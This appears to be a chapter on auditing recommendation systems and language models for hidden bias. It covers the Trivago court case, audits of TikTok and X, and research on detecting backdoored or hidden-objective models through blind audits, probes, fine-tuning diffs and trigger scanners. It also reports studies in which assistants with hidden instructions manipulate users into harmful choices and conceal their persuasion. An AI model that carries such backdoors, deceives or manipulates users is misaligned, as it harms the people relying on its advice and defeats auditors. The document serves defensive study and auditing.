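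The test mainly misses bias towards items that users like. A traveller whose agent booked United's 12:25 flight instead of Frontier's at noon would probably have called the recommendation satisfactory, because they never saw the better option. An honest operator can also fail the test if the engine's errors are not independent. Fake accounts that promote a bad kettle to everyone would produce a cluster of disappointments, and so would an overpraised film. The recommendations would be skewed in both cases, but the operator wouldn't have planned it.

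### What the experts found at Trivago

Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel. For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type and made the others less prominent. Its television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". The booking sites paid Trivago a fee for every click on their offers and could bid to pay more or less per click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in 2018. It argued, among other things, that people would wrongly assume the green offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best.

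In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), each side hired a computer expert, and both had access to the ranking formula and to Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment reports the figures they agreed on.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Green offer was the cheapest | 33.2% of listings |
| Green offer was dearer than the cheapest | 66.8% of listings |
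| Green offer was within 1% of the cheapest price | 63.1% of listings |
| Green offer was within 10% of the cheapest price | 88.7% of listings |
| Green offer carried the highest fee | 56% of listings |
| Green offer carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer | 95.9% of listings where it was dearer |

The 66.8% figure makes the problem sound worse for customers than it was, because in almost half of those cases the price difference was 1% or less. Still, in about one listing in nine, the green offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest. Outsiders could have compared the displayed prices, but they would have missed cheaper offers that Trivago had filtered out because their fees were too low. They also couldn't have calculated the 95.9% figure, because the fees weren't public.

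The experts disagreed about whether price or the fee mattered more. The ACCC's expert trained a model to predict which offer would win. The fee accounted for 59% of the model's predictive power on one of three dates, and price accounted for no more than 1% on any of them. Trivago's expert changed the inputs to the formula and observed how the ranking changed. By that method, price had 46% to 60% of the influence and the fee had 34% to 45%.

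Both results can be right. Trivago's expert compared the problem to renting flats in a neighbourhood where they all cost about the same. Renters seem to choose by natural light, but only because an overpriced flat would get no visitors. In the same way, price decided which hotel offers were in contention, and the fee often decided between them. The judge found it unnecessary to choose between the methods because they measured different things. Even by the Trivago expert's method, the fee was the second most important factor. When a factor is said to "explain 59%" of a ranking, it helps to know whether that means deciding which offers are in contention or deciding between those that are.

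Trivago's expert also argued that the more expensive offers were often better. He checked 85 listings for extras such as breakfast and free cancellation. He found that the green offer and the cheapest one usually differed in these extras, and that the significant differences favoured the green offer. The formula didn't include the extras, but he inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers. The judge rejected this inference because nobody knew how the sites set their bids, and the expert hadn't estimated what the extras were worth.

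The judge found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the Federal Court of Australia later dismissed its appeal. The company had to pay A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties*. In the ACCC's *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, the regulator's chair said that Trivago based its rankings "primarily" on who paid it most. The ACCC's own expert reached that conclusion, but the figures that the experts agreed on are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

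The case also shows how much the top position matters. Over 13 months, users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions, and on an offer in the longer list behind the "More Deals" button in 1.4 million. This is partly because many green offers were good, but most users evidently didn't look much further.

### Test accounts on TikTok and X

No court has examined TikTok's ranking formula in this way, so researchers have had to rely on test accounts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is the largest of these studies. Every week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party, while the other three started with no political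 history. Each account then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of that content attacked Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw.

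The baseline here is equal treatment of the two parties, but an algorithm that wasn't designed to favor either one could still recommend Republican creators more if their videos were more popular. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), found that leading Republican channels had more followers and likes. The researchers tried 48 models that adjusted for likes, comments, shares and followers, but the skew was larger than any of them predicted. They couldn't adjust for how long real users watched each video, because TikTok doesn't show this to outsiders.

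The training videos weren't perfectly matched either. The Republican ones came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders, so TikTok may have been responding partly to a preference for one kind of channel. Only 323 of the 567 attempted runs were usable, because some phones lost their connections and TikTok detected some of the accounts as bots. After 11 November TikTok stepped up its bot detection, which ended the study early. A platform can stop an outside audit this way without answering its findings, and one that recognises test accounts could also show them a fairer feed than real users get. As a partial check, the researchers surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely to report seeing content that favoured their own side.

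Testers have a more convenient baseline on X, where users can switch from the algorithmic "For You" feed to the chronological "Following" feed. Morosini and colleagues compared the two in the weeks after the 2024 election, using over 200,000 views of posts. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content. It increased right-leaning content even for left-leaning accounts and reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning ones.

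Comparing a feed with the chronological one shows what the algorithm changed, but not what an unbiased algorithm would have changed. A system that promotes whatever gets reactions might spread angry posts from either side, and the most popular posts in the weeks after a Republican victory may well have leaned right. Changing an account's displayed age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. It had statistically significant effects for some personas, about twice as many as chance would produce, so perhaps half are false alarms.

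*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes another test of X during the same election, with 120 accounts and more than nine million posts. The number of accounts matters more than the number of posts, for the same reason that the hourly measurements on TikTok were misleading.

Platforms can run better experiments on themselves, because they can randomly assign real users to different feeds. Ibrahim and Girmay describe one at Twitter (now X), which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. But the study found no significant link between individual politicians' party and how much the algorithm amplified them, so here too the result depended on what the researchers measured.

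Twitter also published its recommendation code in March 2023, which opened the ranking system to public audit, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Outsiders can search the code for an explicit penalty like the airlines', but, as with Grok's published instructions, they can't be sure the published version is the one in use.

### Biases that almost never appear

All of these tests look for a skew that is present most of the time. If a bias appears only after a rare trigger, the chance that a test includes the trigger at least once is:

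chance = 1 − (1 − trigger rate)^queries

If a bias is triggered by 1 query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 9.5% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 queries. For any trigger rate, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by that rate.

Even then the tester has to recognise the biased answer. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain fund in 5% of ordinary conversations and always recommends it after the trigger. In 30,000 answers, the fund will appear about 1,500 times without the trigger, and the trigger will add only about three more. The tester would need over 80 million queries to each version to detect such a small rise by counting. A single answer can reveal the trigger only if it is strange enough to stand out, such as a recommendation of the fund to someone who asked about bicycles. The tester can then repeat that query,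 removing one phrase at a time until the odd answer stops.

A good guess about the trigger greatly reduces the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose 1 in 10,000 queries triggers the bias, and all of these come from people with a large inheritance to invest, who send 1% of all queries. The trigger rate within that group is then 1 in 100, so a tester who poses as these people needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of triggering the bias, instead of about 30,000. But if the trigger is a secret phrase that no ordinary customer would type, random questions won't contain it, however many the tester asks.

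### From a skew to an intention

A test can establish that an assistant favours Aldermere without showing that anyone planned it. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues write in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that the skew they found could come from intentional design, from the way the system responds to the content people post, or from both.

Evidence of intent is stronger the less likely it would be if the skew were an accident. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody planted the preference for Aldermere, and then finds evidence that is five times as likely if somebody did as if nobody did. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of 36%. A second, unrelated piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if the preference was planted raises the probability to 85%. The investigator usually has to guess these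 ratios, but estimating them helps to separate strong evidence from weak.

Aldermere's gain from the skew is weak evidence that it is deliberate, because every skew benefits somebody. The evidence is stronger if, across many suppliers, the skew increases with how much Aldermere earns from each. There was a similar pattern at Trivago, where the more expensive offers shown in green nearly always carried higher fees. Even there, the company could argue that better offers attracted higher bids.

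Timing can help show whether a bias is deliberate if someone has been asking the assistant the same questions every week. If Aldermere's share of recommendations jumps in the week it signs a marketing contract with the operator, while its price and reviews stay the same and no competitor's share rises, an accident becomes less plausible. But if the operator signs ten such contracts a year, each in a different week, about 19% of weeks include a signing, so a single jump could easily coincide with one by chance.

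A change log can connect the jump to a particular edit and the person who made or approved it. This shows that somebody made the change deliberately, but not necessarily why. An engineer may have adjusted a setting to fix slow answers without realising that it would help Aldermere. The log is more revealing if it also records what the engineer tested before the change, because a test that measured Aldermere's sales would be hard to explain if the aim was only to fix slow answers.

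Contracts, emails and code are usually the best evidence, as the emails were at Practice Fusion. Trivago's ranking formula included the fee as an input, so the fee's influence was no accident. That didn't prove that Trivago wanted to mislead people, and the company called none of its officers or employees to explain the design. The court could still rule against Trivago because the case depended on what the website led consumers to believe.

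Most outside testers can't demand such documents, but a regulator or court often can. A well-designed test can give them a reason to do so and identify the product, customers and dates to ask about.

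## Auditing a language model for a hidden preference

Counting recommendations works when the auditor knows which brand, fund or politician a model might favour. Otherwise, the auditor first has to form a suspicion. Some methods for doing this need only a chat window, while others need the model's weights, which let the auditor record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text.

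| Method | Access it needs | What it gives the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended probing | Ordinary chat | Odd behaviour to follow up |
| Completing raw text | An interface that accepts text outside the chat format | Passages that may resemble the training material |
| Comparing decisions with stated reasons | Ordinary chat and some cases known to be clean | Individual decisions to review |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | The weights | Signs of what the model is processing as it answers |
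| Comparing a tuned model with its original | The weights of both, or both models' word probabilities | Words and topics that the tuning made more likely |
| Reconstructing a trigger | The weights | Phrases that may set off a backdoor |

Anyone can use all of these methods on an open model. Customers of a closed model can usually only chat with it, so the other methods require the developer's cooperation or a court order.

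### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditors look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organised one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, giving four human teams a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found this objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked.

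Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, which can start each audit without knowing the answer. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give researchers from the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback, while treating everyone else normally. Others, such as flattery, appeared in many ordinary answers.

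The investigator was the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the target's standing instructions and converse with it, and in most tests it also had one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. Each target model went through 16 audits with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
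|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a second model writing them | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
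| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the auditor supplies the beginning of a text without the chat format, and the model continues it instead of answering as an assistant. The three methods that use the model in unusual ways helped only when a second model generated many varied prompts for them. On its own, the investigator did not try raw text completion at all in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

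The 58.0% success rate is probably too optimistic for a planted commercial preference. Half of the 56 models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and on these the best tool succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of audits, depending on how strongly the model resisted confessing. The other half had learned from example conversations, and the overall rate implies that the tool succeeded in only about 31% of their audits. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour are likely to write something similar when asked to continue a document. A supplier who hides a preference has no reason to train the model on reports about it, so the 31% seems a better guide to how often audits would detect bias learned from slanted example answers.

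The five white-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped with only some models. On the document-trained models that were less resistant to confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the more resistant models, the investigator did nearly four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Each average covers only 14 models, and repeated audits of the same model tend to agree, so small differences between the averages are weak evidence.

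An average can also hide a large gain on one behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's selective opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, this rose to 8 of 16. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared. But using raw text completion with the second model, the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 audits without access to the weights.

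The investigator can misread useful clues. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Petri's transcripts increased the number of audits, out of 64, in which the investigator noticed that a model agreed with users' mistakes from 17 to 41. But they also distracted it from a model that withheld information to protect animals, which it found in 37 audits with the transcripts and 60 without them. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

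All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. An investigator required to make ten guesses would presumably do so even for an untampered model, and a successful audit can include nine wrong guesses. The guesses are useful for choosing what to test next, and those tests need a baseline and enough questions to measure a difference.

### The cost of checking every suspect

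Lamerton and Roger found in 2026 that black-box audits detected almost nothing unless the auditor knew the beneficiary. An auditor who doesn't know can try each possible beneficiary in turn, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Suppose there are 50 possible beneficiaries and 200 conditions that might activate the bias, such as the customer's age or savings, and the auditor holds 20 conversations for each combination:

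50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

If each conversation costs one cent, the total is only $2,000. Paying someone to read the answers would cost more, because at two minutes each they would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. An AI judge could read them instead, but if it flagged 2% of innocent conversations, people would still have to check about 4,000.

Twenty conversations are enough if the bias usually appears when its condition is present, but far too few for a milder preference. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% takes about 330 answers from the suspect model and 330 from the baseline, as calculated earlier. Testing all 10,000 combinations this way would take 6.6 million conversations. At 5% significance per combination, it would also produce about 500 false alarms if the model had no bias.

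Auditors can shorten the list considerably by writing a threat model, which sets out who could have tampered with the system, how they would have reached it and what they would gain. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends funds from 50 managers. Payment and access records show that only four of them pay the bank or supplied material for tuning the model. These four gain only when a customer has money to invest, which leaves 15 of the 200 conditions to test. The search then takes 4 × 15 × 20 = 1,200 conversations, 0.6% of the original number.

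Product recommendations allow another shortcut, because one answer can provide evidence about every product at once. If all 50 managers offer a fund that could suit the customer, the auditor can test them all with the same questions and record which fund the assistant picks. The auditor then needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 conversations, even without knowing who pays the bank. The shortcut doesn't work for a model that covertly helps a politician, because different politicians may benefit in different situations.

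A threat model can also miss the actual bias, as a list of opioid brands would have done for Practice Fusion's pain alert. It therefore makes sense to use some of the effort saved to test random combinations from the discarded part of the list.

### Catching the bias as it acts

A hidden preference might leave signs inside the model while it acts, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess the beneficiary. The simplest tool for finding such signs is a linear probe. The auditor records the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts and finds the direction in which they differ. A direction here is a list of numbers, one for each activation, and the probe uses it to score new texts:

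score = (first number × first activation) + (second number × second activation) + …

A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier probes were almost perfect at detecting when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these probes used general contrasting texts that did not include the trigger.

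Probes may do much worse on a different kind of model or on a backdoor whose maker trained it to evade them. They also have to be running when the backdoor acts, so they are better suited to monitoring a live service than to a one-off inspection. It's unclear whether a probe built to detect misbehaviour would flag a polite recommendation of one mattress over another, because the model may process it like any other recommendation.

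*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made English text continue in French or German. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which an auditor normally can't do.

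Some checks don't need the weights. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, examined models that sort texts into fixed categories, as a decision-support tool might sort loan applications. Their method asks the model for a short reason along with each decision, then measures how little the reason has in common with the text:

drift = 1 − (share of the reason's main words that also appear in the text)

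If the tool refuses a loan because of "unstable employment" and neither word appears in the application, the drift is 1. The full method also uses a second measure of similarity and takes the higher of the two. Liu and Zou set the threshold using 256 clean examples, aiming to flag 5% of clean cases. At this rate, a tool that handles 10,000 clean applications a month would send about 500 of them for unnecessary review.

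The method beat every detector it was compared with, across two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack. But an honest reason can use different words from the text. Detection also drops if the attacker has trained the model to give convincing reasons for its biased decisions, and the more elaborate check, which asks the model to quote its evidence, recovers only part of that loss.

### Comparing a tuned model with its original

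If a company has tuned a public model, an auditor can examine what the tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several methods for doing this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. One version brought up whales whenever asked about classical music. Another responded negatively about Elon Musk. These behaviours resemble those of an assistant that promotes or criticises a product when a certain subject comes up.

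The researchers compared either the weights of the tuned and original models, their activations on ordinary text, or the probabilities they gave to each possible next word. The weight comparison has three steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the tuned ones.
2. Find the directions in which the difference is largest.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words, using the original model's own output layer.

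The best version of this method also estimates how later parts of the model change each direction before it reaches the output. For a model that mentioned whales after a code word, the resulting list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and other common words and word fragments. Comparing word probabilities also put "whale" first, and the best comparison of activations ranked a whale-related word second.

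The researchers then made a version of this model whose ordinary answers showed almost no sign of whales. The best rank of any whale-related word fell to 368th out of 72,558 words in the comparison of activations and to 8,582nd in the comparison of probabilities. The weight comparison still ranked a whale-related word first, and it put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings tested. However, other precautions an attacker could take hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two comparisons, so an auditor should use more than one method.

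The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor has to recognise them in the list. For the model biased against Musk, they included "reckless" and "broken". An auditor who saw these words might conclude that the tuning had made the model more critical, but wouldn't know that Musk was the target.

Tuning a model without a backdoor can also produce suspicious words. To check for this, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most controls did not produce the suspicious words. But for one backdoor, which made the model obey harmful requests, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the tampered model. Tuning had changed how both models refused requests, so these words were not evidence of a backdoor.

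This problem would be common with commercial assistants. A bank that honestly trains its assistant to answer questions about its own funds will probably make the funds' names more prominent. To learn whether the assistant also prefers those funds, the auditor still has to test its advice. The comparison can't reveal a preference that was already in the original model.

### Reconstructing a trigger

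An auditor who suspects a backdoor can also try to recover the phrase that activates it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works because backdoored models often memorise the examples used to install the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write. It repeats this with 510 settings, then searches the outputs for strings that recur. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and measures how far the model processes the string separately from the question, how predictable the answer becomes, and how much the answer differs from the normal one. The scanner combines these measurements into one score and keeps the ten most suspicious strings.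 If any of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The researchers tested 41 models trained to give the same hostile reply to a fixed trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%), along with five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger. It often worked without the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

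The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.95¹³, or 51%. Even a rate of about 20% would produce this result one time in twenty. If few of the models a company scans have backdoors, most of the alarms could therefore be false, as with fake accounts. But staff can type in each reconstructed trigger and see what it does, which makes these alarms easier to check than a score alone.

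Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. But a biased recommender usually has to write a different answer for each customer. Its trigger may also be an ordinary subject, such as fast food, which stands out less than a code word.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor activated by an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used only one model and one sampling setting, so it isn't a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples are a much weaker clue when the trigger is a topic.

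Sometimes the auditor already suspects which product the model promotes and only needs to find what triggers the promotion. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning instead of an exact string. They adjusted a model's activations until it performed the action, then looked for concepts that matched the adjustment. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

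*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML paper, compared several detection methods and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searching for the backdoor was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An auditor who finds such a prompt should therefore try it on the original model before treating it as evidence of tampering.

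### Backdoors that no test can find

Better methods won't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some of them from any practical test. Their proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems would take an impossibly long time to solve, as internet security also assumes. It covers classifiers, which assign an input to a category, and defines a backdoor as undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time satisfies:

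|chance of flagging the backdoored model − chance of flagging an honest one| ≤ a negligible amount

The negligible amount shrinks so quickly as the secret key gets longer that repeating the test doesn't help.

The first result applies to any classifier, but only to tests that use its inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm adds a hidden rule that approves any application with a valid digital signature concealed in unimportant details. Only someone with the firm's secret key can produce such a signature. The model behaves normally on every other application, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor this way, which may be infeasible.

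The second result applies to auditors who can inspect the weights and the training data, but only for certain training methods. These methods choose a set of features at random and then learn how much weight to give each one. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and plant the backdoor by tampering with only the random choices. The bank could in principle prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the firm used them.

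The theorem doesn't show that backdoors in current language models are undetectable, and the methods already described find some of them. It also leaves open whether anyone can prove the second result for the way developers train these models. It doesn't cover contracts, emails or training records, so investigators could still find the backdoor through them.

A signature backdoor is also of limited use for biasing a recommender. It could help someone who controls part of the input, such as a seller who hides a signature in a product listing. It couldn't steer ordinary customers through the questions they type, because those questions contain no signature. A preference that acts on ordinary questions has to change the answers to them, and an auditor with a good baseline and enough questions can measure that change. The theorem therefore means that passing tests can't prove that a model has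 no backdoors, but such an audit can still detect a bias intended to influence the general public.

An attacker who can only poison training data may have fewer options than the trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But the defender needs inputs already labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. An auditor with only a suspicion doesn't have these, and Kaneko's result doesn't cover discovering that a backdoor exists.

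Users can sometimes avoid a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model follows this rule except that it answers 1,000 when the input is 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 20, ask the model about 27 and 20, and subtract the answers: 81 − 60 = 21. The model never receives 7, so the backdoor doesn't activate.

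This defence needs no access to the weights, and it works even if the backdoor is undetectable. But it requires a known rule relating the correct answers to different questions. No such rule lets a customer work out which savings account to open from the answers to two randomly chosen questions, so the proof doesn't cover most of the advice people ask an assistant for.

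## Human review, containment and repair

Operators often rely on the people who receive recommendations to reject bad ones. Experiments suggest that most people don't notice a biased recommendation when the system's advice is the only information they have.

### Whether people notice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions affected diagnoses by 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. They judged two cases unaided, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients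 aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
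| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they raised accuracy by only about two points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may therefore help a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be much smaller than the 11.3 points lost to the bias.

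A biased prediction did about four times as much harm as an accurate one did good. On these figures, clinicians who saw no explanations for the AI's predictions would do better without the AI if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). However, these clinicians worked from written cases, whereas a doctor on a ward can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague.

Those models only gave a rating, whereas a chat assistant can also give arguments for its recommendation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product sold only by pre-order and one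 whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the four options before and after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

One group had a neutral assistant. The second group's assistant had hidden instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

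| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases (62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant). The hidden aim therefore added 26 or 33 percentage points, a large effect either way. Real buyers might resist more, because nobody in the experiment stood to lose money. The assistants also knew each participant's results on a short personality test.

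Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. The researchers didn't ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but among participants who had discussed purchases, 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim mentioned signs of one, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The tactics seem to have made the ulterior motive easier to notice without causing more harmful switches.

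*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment with real products. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so differences in quality can't explain the results. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. To calculate the detection score, the researchers took the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counted zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and averaged the results across participants.

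| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

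Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot tried to persuade them reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it also tried to hide the persuasion. Those who noticed could usually name the right books. The warning and labels may have reduced the persuasion slightly, but with samples of this size, the 5.7-point difference could be chance, and the true reduction could also be as large as 12 points. The comparison is also a little weaker because the groups with and without labels took part a few weeks apart.

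In every group, more than 60% of participants later gave up their book for a one-dollar bonus. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people are probably harder to steer when choosing a pension or a cancer drug. But biased predictions also misled the clinicians in the earlier study, who were working in their own field.

### What a reviewer needs

A common safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Sabour and colleagues had their participants do this, and many still switched to a harmful option. These first judgements are more useful to someone who can compare many of them. A participant who switches to a pre-order fitness tracker experiences it as an ordinary change of mind, but the ratings from the whole group show people moving in the direction the assistant was pushing.

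An employer can make the same comparison. Suppose a purchasing team writes down its preferred supplier before it consults the assistant, and changes its mind in 60 of 200 purchases. If 40 of the 60 changes favour one supplier out of eight, the assistant is probably steering the team towards that supplier. An unbiased assistant might do the same if the team had overlooked a good supplier. To tell the two cases apart, the team needs a second source, such as a price list, a written guideline or a colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's answer.

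None of the three experiments tested how much a second source helps. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books on the web, so the study's low detection scores are for people whose only source was the chatbot.

Reviewers should also read what the assistant wrote about the options it didn't recommend. The persuasive models in the book experiment often played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did more of this, although the experiment can't show that it caused the choice. A reviewer can check whether the objections to the rejected options apply equally to the recommended one.

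Users can also ask for a neutral comparison. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, gave chat models standing instructions that mentioned a sponsorship deal with three airlines. A simulated user then asked for a flight to Mumbai. A sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and an unsponsored one on a similar schedule cost $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

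The table probably works because it shows the two prices side by side before the model recommends anything. It should help less if the assistant leaves out the best option, or if the options differ in ways that are hard to put in a column. The experiment measured what the models recommended, not what people chose. In a separate test, the twelve models promoted payday loans to a user in financial distress in 79% to 100% of trials. Maier and colleagues don't expect price-comparison sites or better-informed users to solve that problem.

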